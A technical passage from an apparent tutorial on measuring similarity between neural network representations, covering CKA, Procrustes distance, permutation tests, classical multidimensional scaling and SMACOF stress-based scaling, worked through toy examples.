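The canonical correlation of 1 correctly describes what A and C have in common. Suppose a linear readout, meaning a weighted sum of units plus a constant, must output 0 for animals and 1 for vehicles. In A, it can multiply the second unit by 1/3, and in C, it can use the second unit as it is. Any other linear readout of A also has an exact counterpart in C.

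The other scores differ from 1 because they depend on how strongly each network expresses each contrast. The units of A and C match one to one and are uncorrelated with each other, so three of the scores reduce to cosines between short lists of weights:

- For mean canonical correlation, both networks have weights (1, 1), and the cosine is 1.
- For the Procrustes cosine, the weights are the side lengths of the rectangles, (1, 3) and (3, 1), and the cosine is 0.60.
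- For CKA, the weights are the squared side lengths, (1, 9) and (9, 1), and the cosine is 0.22.

Whether these weights should count depends on the noise in the responses and the limits on the readout. If every unit carried noise with a standard deviation of 1, animals and vehicles would be three standard deviations apart in A but only one in C, and a readout of C would make many more mistakes. With no noise and no limit on the size of the readout's weights, A and C could be read out equally well. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* notes that a full distance matrix captures what any linear decoder could read. The possible readouts don't determine the matrix, however, since A and C allow the same readouts but have different matrices. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) showed that CKA and CCA can both be interpreted as the average alignment between the best linear readouts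 of two networks.

A measure that is sensitive to weights also responds when the weights change for reasons unrelated to information. If A had nine identical copies of its first unit, the distance between cat and dog would grow from 1 to √9 = 3. The rectangle would become a square, and CKA with the original A would fall to 0.78, although the copies add no information. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves more generally that two networks can share the same essential features and still have a linear CKA below 1, because rescaling or duplicating features changes their weights.

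Units with very large activations are a more serious practical problem. The unit from the previous section with a value of 20 for the truck made the distances in A and C correlate at 0.99. It also raises CKA from 0.22 to 0.999 and the Procrustes cosine from 0.60 to 0.994, so changing the score doesn't remove the need to check the activations.

### Why a map needs a metric

To draw a map of networks, a researcher has to turn similarities into distances. The obvious method, subtracting the score from 1, can produce distances that no map could show. With the Procrustes cosine, A is 0.11 from D and D is 0.11 from C, so A and C could be at most 0.22 apart on any map, but their computed distance is 0.40. This breaks the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route can't be longer than a detour, and adding more dimensions to the map doesn't help. The method also fails on the same three networks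 with CKA (0.22 + 0.22 < 0.78), the Pearson correlation (0.44 + 0.44 < 1.38) and the Spearman correlation (0.13 + 0.13 < 0.50).

Taking the arccosine of the score solves the problem, because a cosine similarity is the cosine of an angle, and angles obey the triangle inequality. For the Procrustes cosine, A and C are 53.1 degrees apart, and D is 26.6 degrees from each. D is exactly halfway between them, as one would expect of the square.

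The proof in Williams and colleagues' paper is short. Let u, v and w be three vectors of length 1, and write θ for the angle between two of them. Split u and w each into a part along v and a part at right angles to v. Then

cos θ(u, w) = cos θ(u, v) cos θ(v, w) + k sin θ(u, v) sin θ(v, w),

where k is the cosine of the angle between the two right-angled parts. Since k is at least −1, the right-hand side is at least cos(θ(u, v) + θ(v, w)). A larger cosine means a smaller angle, so θ(u, w) can't exceed θ(u, v) + θ(v, w).

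For CKA, the vectors are the centred Gram matrices, each scaled to length 1. Lange and colleagues call this distance angular CKA and used it for most of their maps of layers because they found its results the easiest to interpret. The argument for Procrustes needs one more step, because Procrustes finds a separate rotation for each pair of networks. Rotating the first network onto the second and then the second onto the third gives one possible rotation of the first onto the third. The best rotation fits at least as well, so the distance from the first network to the third is at most the sum of the other two distances. The argument fails for transformations that stretch, because they change the distances being added.

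Williams and colleagues checked how often the triangle inequality fails in real data. They compared 48 regions of the mouse brain by their responses to 1,600 frames of film. With one minus the Spearman correlation, 14 of the 1,128 pairs of regions were involved in at least one violation. A second measure, one minus a mean canonical correlation with α set to 1, which is the same as one minus the Procrustes cosine, gave 17. Violations were much more common among artificial networks. In the first layer of image classifiers from NAS-Bench-101, a large collection of network designs, the second measure produced violations in 10,128 of 100,000 randomly sampled pairs.

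The difference makes sense given the shape of the arccosine. One minus the score is almost linear in the angle when the score is close to 0, but it shrinks much faster than the angle when the score is close to 1, so a detour through several similar networks looks too short. NAS-Bench-101 has many such detours because it contains so many networks and their first layers all have the same design.

It is harder to judge how much harm leaving out the arccosine does in practice. Williams and colleagues grouped the brain regions with and without it, and the two tree diagrams had a similarity of 85.1%. That is close, but the arccosine takes almost no extra computation, so there is little reason to leave it out.

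A distance can be a metric without being useful. Lange and colleagues give the example of a distance that is 0 between equivalent representations and 1 between all others. It satisfies every rule for a metric, but a map based on it would show only which networks have equivalent representations. A metric also does not guarantee an accurate flat map, since angles on a many-dimensional sphere rarely fit into two dimensions without distortion.

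### Bias from few inputs or few units

The scores so far describe the chosen inputs. Researchers usually want to know about all the inputs a network might receive, and a small sample can be badly misleading. If two activation matrices contain nothing but independent random numbers, their CKA ought to be 0. For m inputs and layers with n₁ and n₂ units, all large numbers, it is instead about

1 / √((1 + m/n₁)(1 + m/n₂)).

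This value is 0.09 for 10,000 inputs and 1,000 units in each layer, 0.5 for 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units, and 0.98 for 1,000 photographs and two flattened convolutional layers of 65,536 units each.

This bias comes from the crowding described earlier, which leaves both Gram matrices with large values on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, so they look alike whatever the small values are. Real layers have fewer independent directions than units, so the bias is smaller than the formula suggests, but it still grows with width.

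Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, showed how this can distort a real comparison. They compared two image networks with human brain activity, using functional MRI recordings for 720 images and magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings of the brain's magnetic fields for 1,854. When they shuffled the brain responses so that these no longer matched the images, uncorrected CKA fell only slightly for the MRI data and stayed the same for MEG. Nearly all of the apparent similarity was therefore unrelated to how the brain responded to particular images.

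The correction they recommend, debiased CKA, sets the diagonal of each Gram matrix to zero and adjusts the centring to match. If a is an entry of the matrix after this first step, the entry for two different inputs i and j becomes

aᵢⱼ − Rᵢ/(m − 2) − Rⱼ/(m − 2) + T/((m − 1)(m − 2)),

where Rᵢ is the sum of row i and T is the sum of the whole matrix. The score is again a cosine similarity, but it can now be negative. For A and C it is −0.32, compared with an uncorrected 0.22, which removes the disagreement in sign with the Pearson correlation. In Murphy and colleagues' data, debiased CKA was zero for shuffled responses and positive, though small, for the correctly matched MRI responses. It also recovered an established finding that uncorrected CKA had hidden, namely that early visual areas of the brain resemble the early layers of image networks and later areas resemble later layers.

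Recording only some of the units introduces a different bias. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) showed in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* that it makes debiased CKA too low. The size of the error depends on the effective dimension γ, which is the number of directions that share the variance, with weaker directions counting for less. If both representations have the same γ and researchers record q units from each, the score is multiplied by about 1/(1 + (γ − 1)/q). With γ = 100 and q = 100, two perfectly matched representations would score about 0.5.

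Murphy and colleagues presented debiased CKA as a solution to the effect of the number of units, because it gives 0 for random matrices of any width. Chun and colleagues reply that this works only when the true similarity is 0. Debiased CKA corrects for the sampling of inputs but not for the sampling of units, and tests with random matrices don't expose the difference. Their estimator corrects for both. They tested it by splitting the electrodes in one region of a monkey's visual cortex into two sets, which should on average have a CKA of 1. The older estimators gave much lower values, while theirs came close to 1 even with few electrodes.

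Debiased CKA is usually enough for artificial networks, since researchers can record every unit. The estimator of Chun and colleagues is useful when researchers keep only a random subset of units to save memory. It is less convenient for maps, because an estimate can exceed 1, where the arccosine is undefined.

Procrustes distance also needs many inputs, because a rotation can fit accidental patterns when there are only a few. Williams and colleagues found that the distance between two flattened convolutional layers was still rising after they had used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The version that treats image positions as separate rows levelled off with fewer images. Scores that ignore more kinds of transformation generally need more inputs.

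### Permutation tests

The 499,500 distances among 1,000 inputs are not independent. Each input is involved in 999 distances, so one unusual input affects all 999. The distances also constrain one another through the triangle inequality. An ordinary significance test treats the distances as independent observations, so it greatly overstates the evidence, and even a tiny correlation between two matrices would look significant.

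The standard solution is the Mantel test, which Nathan Mantel introduced in 1967 to look for clusters of cancer cases in space and time. The steps, as Guillot and Rousset (2011), in *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, describe them, are:

1. Compute the similarity between the two distance matrices.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one network, which reorders the rows and columns of its matrix together.
3. Compute the similarity again, and repeat the shuffling many times.
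4. Compare the original similarity with the shuffled ones.

If the two matrices agree at least as well after s of K random shuffles as they did in the original order, the p-value is (1 + s)/(K + 1). Shuffling whole inputs keeps each matrix intact as a set of distances and breaks only the link between the two networks.

In the four-input example, A and B have a Pearson correlation of 1 over six distances, which would count as overwhelming evidence in an ordinary test. But there are only 24 ways to order four inputs, and four of them leave A's matrix unchanged because of the rectangle's symmetry. The exact p-value is therefore 4/24, or about 0.17, so even a perfect match is not significant with four inputs arranged this way.

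A high p-value does not show that two representations are unrelated. *A Kernel Independence Test for Geographical Language Variation* (2016) stresses that the Mantel test checks for correlation between distances, which is narrower than dependence between the underlying variables. For example, A and C determine each other exactly, but their distances correlate negatively. When a test shuffles the inputs, its chance of detecting a relation also depends on the score it uses. *Measures of dependence between random vectors and tests of independence* (2013), a literature review, reports simulations in which the Mantel test did worse than a test based on a generalised RV coefficient. The original RV coefficient is the same as linear CKA.

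Shuffling can also correct a score for chance similarity. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) finds the threshold τ that only 5% of shuffled scores exceed, then replaces a score s with (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or with 0 if s is below τ. This works for any score with a maximum of 1. For example, if τ is 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2.

Shuffling can also correct for the bias that comes from searching for the best match. Many studies compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so deeper networks look more similar even if all the scores are due to chance. The correction is to repeat the whole search after each shuffle, using the same shuffle for every layer, and compare the highest real score with the highest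 shuffled scores.

The hypothesis in their title is that the representations of different models, including image and language models, become more alike as the models grow. Gröger and colleagues tested it on 204 pairs of an image model and a language model, using 1,024 images with matching text. Before calibration, the language model's ability had a correlation of 0.86 with linear CKA and 0.89 with the Procrustes score. Calibration reduced these correlations to 0.45 and 0.39. The correlation with a score that counts the nearest neighbours an input shares across the two models stayed near 0.85. Width and depth therefore accounted for much of the apparent convergence in overall shape, but not for the agreement about which inputs are close together.

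Calibrated scores are better suited to such tests than to maps, because calibration can break the triangle inequality again. If τ were 0.5 for all three pairs of A, C and D, the calibrated Procrustes angles would be 37.9 degrees from A to D and from D to C, but 78.5 degrees from A to C, which is more than the other two combined.

All these tests assume that the inputs are exchangeable, meaning that any order would have been equally likely. Guillot and Rousset tested what happens when this assumption fails by simulating pairs of unrelated variables at 50 places on a map, with nearby places having similar values. With the strongest spatial pattern, the false positive rate was between 25% and 40% instead of the intended 5%, and it reached 55% with 200 places. Shuffling destroys the spatial pattern as well as the link between the variables, so the shuffled scores vary too little.

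Successive frames of a film, tokens from one text and patches from one tissue slide have this problem, because neighbouring or related inputs produce similar responses in almost any network. The shuffling has to preserve these groups. If every slide has the same number of patches, for example, one can shuffle whole slides and keep each slide's patches together. The effective sample size is closer to the number of slides than to the number of patches.

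## Classical multidimensional scaling and its link to PCA

Classical multidimensional scaling converts a distance matrix into coordinates by a fixed calculation, without trial and error. Warren Torgerson published it in 1952, and it is also called Torgerson scaling or principal coordinates analysis.

### The algorithm

For m points with distance matrix D, the steps are:

1. Square every distance. Below, D² means the table of squared distances, not D multiplied by D.
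2. Double-centre the table by computing B = −½JD²J, where J is the identity matrix with 1/m subtracted from every entry. This is the same centring that links RSA to CKA (subtract the row and column averages, add back the overall average), followed by multiplication by −½.
3. Find the eigenvectors of B, the lists of numbers that B only rescales, and their eigenvalues, the factors by which it rescales them. Scale each eigenvector to length 1 and put the largest eigenvalue first.
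4. Multiply each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue. The first two results hold the horizontal and vertical coordinates of all m points.

In network A, the squared distances are 1, 9 and 10. Every row of D² averages 5, and so does the whole table, so each entry of B is (5 − d²)/2:

| B for A | cat | dog | car | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2.5 | 2 | −2 | −2.5 |
| dog | 2 | 2.5 | −2.5 | −2 |
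| car | −2 | −2.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| truck | −2.5 | −2 | 2 | 2.5 |

One eigenvector is (−½, −½, ½, ½), with eigenvalue 9. Another is (−½, ½, −½, ½), with eigenvalue 1, and the remaining eigenvalues are 0. Multiplying these two eigenvectors by √9 and √1 respectively puts the cat at (−1.5, −0.5), the dog at (−1.5, 0.5), the car at (1.5, −0.5) and the truck at (1.5, 0.5). This is the original rectangle, turned on its side and centred on the origin. The first axis, which separates animals from vehicles, accounts for 9/(9 + 1) = 90% of the variance.

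Reversing all the signs in an eigenvector gives an equally valid eigenvector, so the map can come out mirrored, and its left and right have no meaning. According to R Documentation's *Classical (Metric) Multidimensional Scaling*, the manual page for the method in the statistical language R, the reflection can differ between computers.

### Why the result equals PCA

The algorithm works because double-centring turns squared Euclidean distances into inner products. Tsang and Pereira (2014), in *Taking all positive eigenvectors is suboptimal in classical multidimensional scaling*, give the derivation line by line. Shift the responses so that their average is zero, which doesn't change any distance, and write xᵢ for the shifted response to input i. Then

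dᵢⱼ² = ‖xᵢ‖² − 2xᵢ·xⱼ + ‖xⱼ‖².

Let s be the average of ‖x‖² over all inputs. The average over row i is ‖xᵢ‖² + s, because the responses sum to zero and the inner products cancel. Similarly, the average over column j is ‖xⱼ‖² + s, and the average of the whole table is 2s. Subtracting the row and column averages from each entry and adding the overall average leaves −2xᵢ·xⱼ, and multiplying by −½ gives xᵢ·xⱼ. So B is the centred Gram matrix XXᵀ, where X is the centred activation matrix.

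PCA starts from XᵀX instead, which has one row and one column per unit. It finds the matrix's eigenvectors v and plots Xv. If XᵀXv = λv, multiplying both sides by X gives XXᵀ(Xv) = λ(Xv), so Xv is an eigenvector of B with the same eigenvalue. Its squared length is vᵀXᵀXv = λ, matching the squared length from step 4. PCA of the activations and classical MDS of their Euclidean distances therefore give the same map, apart from mirroring. The *ClassicalMDS* page in the manual for scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, notes the same equivalence.

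The choice between PCA and classical multidimensional scaling depends mostly on computation. For 1,000 photographs and a flattened layer of 65,536 units, XᵀX has more than 4 billion entries, while B has 1 million.

The equivalence holds only for Euclidean distances. Cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance between two responses scaled to length 1, and classical MDS squares it again. Responses at angles of 0, 45 and 90 degrees have cosine distances of 0.29, 0.29 and 1, which break the triangle inequality. Taking the square root of each cosine distance first solves this. Scaling every response to length 1 and running PCA gives the same map up to overall size, and R Documentation's *Principal Coordinate Analysis* recommends this shorter route to ecologists who use the equivalent measure, chord distance.

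### Three procedures that papers call PCA

A paper may say that it applied PCA to representations and mean any of three things:

| Procedure | Each point on the map | Distances that classical MDS would need to give the same map |
|---|---|---|
| PCA of activations | one input | Euclidean distances between responses |
| PCA of the rows of a distance matrix | one input, or one network if the matrix is second-level | Euclidean distances between rows |
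| PCA of flattened distance matrices | one network | Euclidean distances between lists of distances |

PCA on the rows of the distance matrix treats an input's distances to all the others as if they were its activations, so two inputs are close on the map if they have similar distances to everything else. For network A, this turns the 3-by-1 rectangle into one measuring 5.16 by 1.16, so the gap between animals and vehicles looks about 4.4 times as wide as the gap within each kind, instead of 3 times. A third axis also appears, with 2% of the variance, although the responses have only two dimensions. PCA on the rows of B would exaggerate the wide gap even more, making the rectangle 9 by 1, because it multiplies each eigenvector by its eigenvalue instead of the eigenvalue's square root.

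PCA of the distance matrix's rows usually shows the same tight, well-separated groups as PCA of the activations, because inputs that lie close together have similar distances to all the other inputs. Lengths on the two maps are not comparable, though, and a paper that reports percentages of variance should specify which procedure they come from.

PCA of flattened matrices gives a map of networks. Each network is represented by the vector that Olah used for meta-SNE, which lists its m(m − 1)/2 distances. In the running example, C is at distance 4 from both A and B. If a researcher first subtracts each vector's mean from its entries and scales the vector to length 1, the distance between two networks becomes √(2 − 2r), where r is the Pearson correlation that RSA uses. PCA then gives the same map as classical MDS of these distances. Flattening centred Gram matrices and scaling them to length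 1 likewise gives distances of √(2 − 2 CKA).

Some methods analyse many distance matrices together and describe both the inputs and the networks. Shinkareva, Wang and Wedell (2013), in *Examining Similarity Structure*, a review of such methods for brain imaging, describe one called INDSCAL, which looks for a single shared map of inputs and gives each brain (or network) a weight for each axis. INDSCAL suits the running example well. The shared map is a square, with one axis for size and one for kind, and the weights on squared differences are (1, 9) for A and (9, 1) for C. Shinkareva and colleagues caution that the shared map may resemble none of the individuals when their weights differ this much, and here neither A nor C arranges the inputs in a square.

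### Distances that no Euclidean space can hold

Some distance matrices don't correspond to any set of points in Euclidean space, however many dimensions it has. Suppose a hub network is at distance 1 from three others, which are at distance 2 from one another. These distances satisfy the triangle inequality, because the path between two outer networks through the hub has length 1 + 1 = 2, the same as the direct distance. But the hub would have to be the midpoint of all three sides of a triangle, which is impossible.

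The eigenvalues of B are 2, 2, 0 and −0.25. The two positive ones give a flat map on which the outer networks form an equilateral triangle with the correct side length of 2. The hub is at the centre, 2/√3 = 1.155 from each corner, so its distances are 15% too long. A third axis can't fix this because there are no more positive eigenvalues.

Gower (1985) explains the general rule in *Properties of Euclidean and Non-Euclidean Distance Matrices*, building on a theorem by Isaac Schoenberg. Distances are Euclidean exactly when B has no negative eigenvalue. If B has negative eigenvalues, each squared distance is a sum over the axes with positive eigenvalues minus a sum over the axes with negative ones. For the hub, this is 4/3 − 1/3 = 1. Coordinates on the axes with negative eigenvalues are imaginary, so a plot has to omit them, which removes the subtraction and makes distances too long.

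A metric can still produce negative eigenvalues, and angular CKA is an example. Take networks A, C and D, with D halfway between A and C, and add a network E whose single unit outputs 0 for the cat and the truck and 1 for the dog and the car. This contrast is uncorrelated with the other two, so E has a CKA of 0 with each of the other networks and is 90 degrees from them. A and C are 77.3 degrees apart. In a Euclidean space, D would have to be the midpoint of A and C, and by Pythagoras's theorem it would be 81.3 degrees from E, not 90.

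The negative eigenvalue does little harm here because it is only about 1% the size of the largest positive one. Researchers can avoid it by replacing the angle with √(2 − 2 CKA), the straight-line distance between the two scaled Gram matrices. D is then no longer exactly halfway, since the path through D has length 1.32 and the direct distance is 1.25. This replacement doesn't work for Procrustes, which uses a different rotation for each pair of networks.

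Larger negative eigenvalues call the map into question. PRIMER-e's *Negative eigenvalues*, a page from the manual of a statistics package for ecologists, gives three warning signs:

- The plotted axes together explain more than 100% of the variation.
- One of the plotted axes has a negative eigenvalue.
- The largest negative eigenvalue is bigger in size than the smallest positive one on the plot.

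The hub map shows the first of these, since its two axes have eigenvalues adding up to 4 and the total is only 3.75.

### What the corrections cost

The two usual corrections increase all the distances until the negative eigenvalues disappear. Lingoes's method adds 2c to every squared distance, where c is the size of the most negative eigenvalue. Cailliez's method adds the smallest constant that is enough to the distances themselves. In the hub example, Lingoes's method lengthens the hub's distances to 1.22 and the others to 2.12, which raises the total variation by 20%. Cailliez's method lengthens them to 1.37 and 2.37, which raises it by 49%.

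Both corrections enlarge the hub map but keep its shape, an equilateral triangle with a point in the middle. The new map matches the new distances perfectly, so reporting only the corrected fit would hide the original problem. In less symmetrical cases, Lingoes's method keeps the same eigenvectors but adds c to each eigenvalue, which makes weak axes longer relative to strong ones. R Documentation's *wcmdscale {vegan}* notes that the ecologists Legendre and Anderson recommend Lingoes's method, while R's basic function uses Cailliez's. PRIMER-e considers both unnecessary. For drawing a map, it is usually better to leave the distances uncorrected and report the negative eigenvalues.

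### When another dimension worsens the fit

With Euclidean distances, every added axis brings the map closer to the original matrix. With other distances, the fit can improve at first and then get worse. A train journey example in *The Classical Multidimensional Scaling Revisited* (Mardia and Riley, 2021) helps to explain why. It uses the journey times between five stations in Yorkshire, including the wait for a train, and takes the shorter time of the two directions. Headingley to York takes 71 minutes, but Headingley to Leeds takes 23 and Leeds to York takes 31, so the times break the triangle inequality. The eigenvalues are 3210, 1439, 61, 0 and −964.

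Mardia and Riley give an exact formula for the error in each pair. If uᵢ is the entry for point i in an eigenvector, the squared distance that goes missing from the map between points i and j is the sum of

λ(uᵢ − uⱼ)²

over all the unused eigenvalues λ. A positive unused eigenvalue makes the pair too close on the map, and a negative one makes it too far apart. Headingley and Horsforth differ mainly on the axis with eigenvalue 61, so their 11 minutes shrink to 7.1 on the flat map. Leeds and York differ mainly on the axis with eigenvalue −964, and their 31 minutes grow to 45.5.

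The two kinds of error partly cancel. Adding an axis removes some of the shortening but none of the lengthening, so the distances may end up too long overall. Sonthalia, Van Buskirk and colleagues (2021), in *How can classical multidimensional scaling go wrong?*, turned this into a formula for the total error, which they define as the sum of squared differences between the squared distances in the matrix and on the map. In terms of the eigenvalues of B, it is

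4 × (sum of the squares of the unused eigenvalues) + 4 × (sum of the unused eigenvalues)² + a third term,

where the third term depends on the eigenvectors and stayed roughly constant in their experiments. Adding an axis with eigenvalue λ always reduces the sum of squares. But if S is the sum of the unused eigenvalues before the axis is added, the first two terms together change by −8Sλ. Ignoring the third term, another axis therefore helps only while S is positive. For the stations, S is 61 − 964 = −903 after two axes, and a third axis does make the total error slightly larger.

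Tsang and Pereira had already encountered the problem in a real matrix of distances between 296 items. The matrix had 103 positive eigenvalues, but the error was lowest with five axes, and using all 103 gave a worse fit than using three. They reduced the lowest error by 18% by choosing new axis lengths instead of using the square roots of the eigenvalues.

Sonthalia and colleagues also tested whether the worse fit matters in practice. They took 2,000 images from each of three standard collections, including CIFAR-10, and made the distances between them non-Euclidean in three ways: by adding random noise, by measuring the shortest path through a network of neighbouring images, and by removing some pixels and comparing only the rest. They placed the images in spaces of 1 to 1,000 dimensions and trained a small neural network to classify them from their coordinates. Its accuracy fell significantly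 as the number of dimensions grew. When they first adjusted the distances to offset the negative eigenvalues, accuracy fell much less or not at all.

These distances were non-Euclidean by design, so the result doesn't apply to Euclidean distances between activations. It is more relevant to researchers who keep dozens of axes from a second-level matrix and then cluster the networks. They should check the sum of the unused eigenvalues instead of assuming that more axes are safer.

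### What "variance explained" guarantees

The percentage of variance explained is the sum of the eigenvalues for the map's axes divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. If the distances are Euclidean, this is also the share of the total squared distance that the map keeps, because the eigenvalues add up to the sum of all squared distances divided by m. In network A, the six squared distances add up to 40, and a map with only the first axis keeps 36, or 90%. But this map puts the cat and the dog at one point and the car and the truck at another. The percentage is still high because it averages over all pairs, and long distances dominate the average.

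For Euclidean distances, a map made this way can shorten a distance but never lengthen it. Two points are therefore at least as far apart in the layer as they are on the map, and points that look close on the map may be far apart in the layer. The squared distance lost between any two points is at most twice the largest unused eigenvalue. For A's one-axis map, this limit is 2 and the actual loss is 1.

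With many points, that limit allows large errors. Suppose 1,000 inputs lie in a plane at a typical distance of 1.4 from one another, and one input at the centre moves 5 units perpendicular to the plane. The flat map still explains 97.6% of the variance, but it shows the most unusual input at the centre of the others, possibly right beside an input that is really 5 units away.

A map can be useful even if it captures only a small percentage of the variance. In the earlier example of crowded distances, with 500 images each of cats and dogs, the first axis would account for only about 1.1% of it but would separate the cats from the dogs almost perfectly.

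Without such a dominant direction, a low percentage means the map may be misleading. In *The Distance Between the Weights of the Neural Network Is Meaningful*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2021) mapped 1,000 networks by their weights, rather than their responses, before and after training. The points were spread evenly over a sphere, and the researchers concluded that the weights were spread evenly in the original space too. But independent random starting weights are nearly all the same distance apart, so the 999 non-zero eigenvalues are roughly equal. Each axis then holds only about 0.1% of the variance, so a map of two or three axes is very weak evidence about how the weights are spread along the other axes.

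Negative eigenvalues also make the percentage ambiguous. For the railway stations, R reports both 82%, from dividing by the sum of the eigenvalues' absolute values, and 99%, from dividing by the sum of the positive eigenvalues. PRIMER-e divides by the sum of all the eigenvalues with their signs kept, which gives 124%. All three percentages describe the same map, on which Leeds and York are 47% too far apart. The percentage doesn't measure the error for a particular pair, so checking a pair requires comparing the map's distances with the originals directly, as iterative methods based on stress do.

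## Stress-based scaling and how much a flat map distorts

Stress measures the mismatch between the distances on a map and the distances it was made from. Classical MDS fits inner products rather than minimising stress. Stress-based methods move the points step by step until the distances between them match the originals as closely as possible.

### Raw and normalised stress

Write δᵢⱼ for the original distance between points i and j, and dᵢⱼ for their distance on the map. Raw stress adds up the squared errors over all pairs:

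raw stress = Σ(δᵢⱼ − dᵢⱼ)².

This number depends on the units. Measuring the angles between networks in degrees instead of radians multiplies it by about 3,300. Normalised stress divides by the size of the original distances:

normalised stress = √(Σ(δᵢⱼ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σδᵢⱼ²).

Some programs leave out the square root. Joseph Kruskal's 1964 version, called stress-1, divides by Σdᵢⱼ² instead. At a minimum of the stress function, the two versions agree apart from a small adjustment of scale. *More on Multidimensional Scaling and Unfolding in R* (Mair, Groenen and de Leeuw, 2022) reports stress-1 throughout.

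The hub network from the previous section is at distance 1 from three other networks, which are 2 apart from one another. Classical MDS drew the three as a triangle with sides of the correct length, but made each of the hub's distances 0.155 too long. The raw stress of that map is 3 × 0.155² = 0.072, and its normalised stress is √(0.072/15) = 0.069.

### How SMACOF lowers stress

The standard algorithm is SMACOF, short for "scaling by majorizing a complicated function", which Jan de Leeuw introduced in 1977. When all pairs count equally, its steps for n points are:

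1. Choose starting positions, such as the classical map.
2. For each point i and each other point j, find the spot that lies at the correct distance δᵢⱼ from j, in the direction of i's current position.
3. Move i to the average of these n − 1 spots and its own current position. Do this for all points at once.
4. Compute the stress again. Stop if it has fallen by less than some small amount, and otherwise return to step 2.

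If y stands for the current positions, centred on the origin, the new position of point i is

xᵢ = (1/n) Σ (δᵢⱼ/dᵢⱼ)(yᵢ − yⱼ),

with the sum running over all other points j.

On the classical map of the hub example, each outer network is 1.155 from the hub at the centre. Its correct distance from the hub is 1, but its distances to the other two outer networks are already right. The hub therefore places it at 1 from the centre, and the other two place it where it already is, at 1.155. Averaging these three positions with its current one moves it to 1.116. The hub stays where it is, and the sides of the triangle shrink from 2 to 1.933. Raw stress falls from 0.072 to 0.054, and further steps change nothing. The hub's distances are now 12% too long and the others 3% too short, whereas classical MDS had put all the error in the hub's distances.

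De Leeuw and Mair (2011), in *Multidimensional Scaling Using Majorization*, explain why a step can never increase the stress. Multiplying out the squares gives

Σδᵢⱼ² − 2Σδᵢⱼdᵢⱼ + Σdᵢⱼ².

The first sum is constant and the last is a simple quadratic function of the coordinates. The middle sum is harder to minimize because each map distance contains a square root. SMACOF replaces dᵢⱼ in that sum with the component of xᵢ − xⱼ along the old direction yᵢ − yⱼ. This component is never longer than the vector itself, and the middle sum is subtracted, so the new expression is never smaller than the stress. The two are equal at the current positions. A function that lies above another in this way is said to majorize it. Step 3 finds the exact minimum of the new expression. The stress at the new positions is therefore at most this minimum, which is at most the stress at the old positions.

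Kruskal's original algorithm moved the points a little way down the slope of the stress function. According to *Generalizing Psychological Similarity Spaces to Unseen Stimuli* (2019), de Leeuw objected that the slope is undefined when two points coincide, and that Kruskal had not proved that the algorithm converges. SMACOF is still being developed. In *Yet Another Smacof* (2025), de Leeuw rewrote it in C and made it five to fifty times as fast as the earlier R function on his examples.

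SMACOF can also give each pair of points its own weight, with a weight of 0 for a missing distance. This helps with large collections of networks, where computing every distance takes a lot of processor time. Williams and colleagues compared every pair among 2,000 networks, and their experiments, including pilot runs, took 260 core-years.

Stress-based and classical maps can place unusual points differently. In an earlier example, all but one of 1,000 inputs lay in a plane, and the other was 5 units above the centre. Classical MDS puts that input in the middle of the map, about 4 units too close to a typical other input. Placing it 5 units outside the group reduces the typical error to about 0.7 units, so a stress-based map shows it as an outlier.

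### Local minima and starting positions

SMACOF can stop at a map that no small movement improves, even though a much better one exists. This is easiest to see on a line. By Procrustes angle, network D is exactly halfway between A and C, 26.6 degrees from each, so a line can show all three distances exactly. But if the starting order is A, C, D, the algorithm stops with C 35.4 degrees from A and D 44.3 degrees from A, at a normalised stress of 0.47 instead of the possible 0. To reach the correct order, C and D would have to pass through each other, which would first raise the stress. Points in a plane can move around one another, so this problem is less common there, but it still occurs.

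The usual precaution is to run the algorithm from many random starting positions as well as from the classical map, and keep the result with the lowest stress. Mair and colleagues did this with people's ratings of how similar 12 countries are. The classical start gave a stress of 0.2185, and the best of 100 random starts gave 0.2178.

The gain was tiny in that case, but relying on random starts alone can be worse. *How Scale Breaks "Normalized Stress" and KL Divergence* (Smelser, Gunaratne and colleagues, 2025) compared ten MDS runs on each of 24 data sets with a PCA map of the same data. After adjustment for map size, PCA had the lower stress in 14% of the comparisons. PCA doesn't try to minimise stress, so in those cases MDS must have stopped short of the best map.

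Two maps with almost the same stress can look different. Mair and colleagues describe a procedure in which the researcher saves every solution, rotates the solutions to match one another, measures how similar they are and draws a map of the solutions themselves. They suggest choosing the most interpretable solution among those with acceptable stress. That choice is risky for maps of networks, because the most interpretable solution may just be the one the researcher expected. If good solutions fall into several distinct groups, it is better to show one from each.

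### Keeping only the order of distances

Roger Shepard in 1962 and Kruskal in 1964 developed non-metric scaling, which tries to preserve only the order of the distances. It suits data whose numbers have no definite scale. In *Non-verbal Perception of Room Acoustics using Multi Dimensional Scaling* (2025), for example, listeners compared nine items in pairs and rated how different they sounded from 1 to 7, but a pair rated 6 need not sound twice as different as a pair rated 3.

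The algorithm adds a step to each round of SMACOF. After moving the points, it replaces the original distances with new target values, called disparities. These are as close as possible to the current map distances but never decrease as the original distances increase. Suppose four pairs, ordered from smallest to largest original distance, have map distances of 1, 3, 2 and 4. The second and third are in the wrong order, so both receive their average, and the disparities are 1, 2.5, 2.5 and 4. The squared errors add up to 0.5, which gives a stress-1 of √(0.5/30) = 0.13.

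This freedom makes the stress much lower. Mair and colleagues scaled the same correlations among eight intelligence tests in several ways. Ratio scaling, which allows only a change of overall scale, gave a stress of 0.227. Interval scaling, which also allows an added constant, gave 0.080, and ordinal scaling, which keeps only the order, gave 0.015. A stress value is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper says which kind of scaling produced it. For the hub network, ordinal scaling gives a stress of 0 even on the classical map, because the hub's distances are still the shortest. A reader could take that 0 to mean the map is perfect, although no Euclidean space can reproduce the network's distances.

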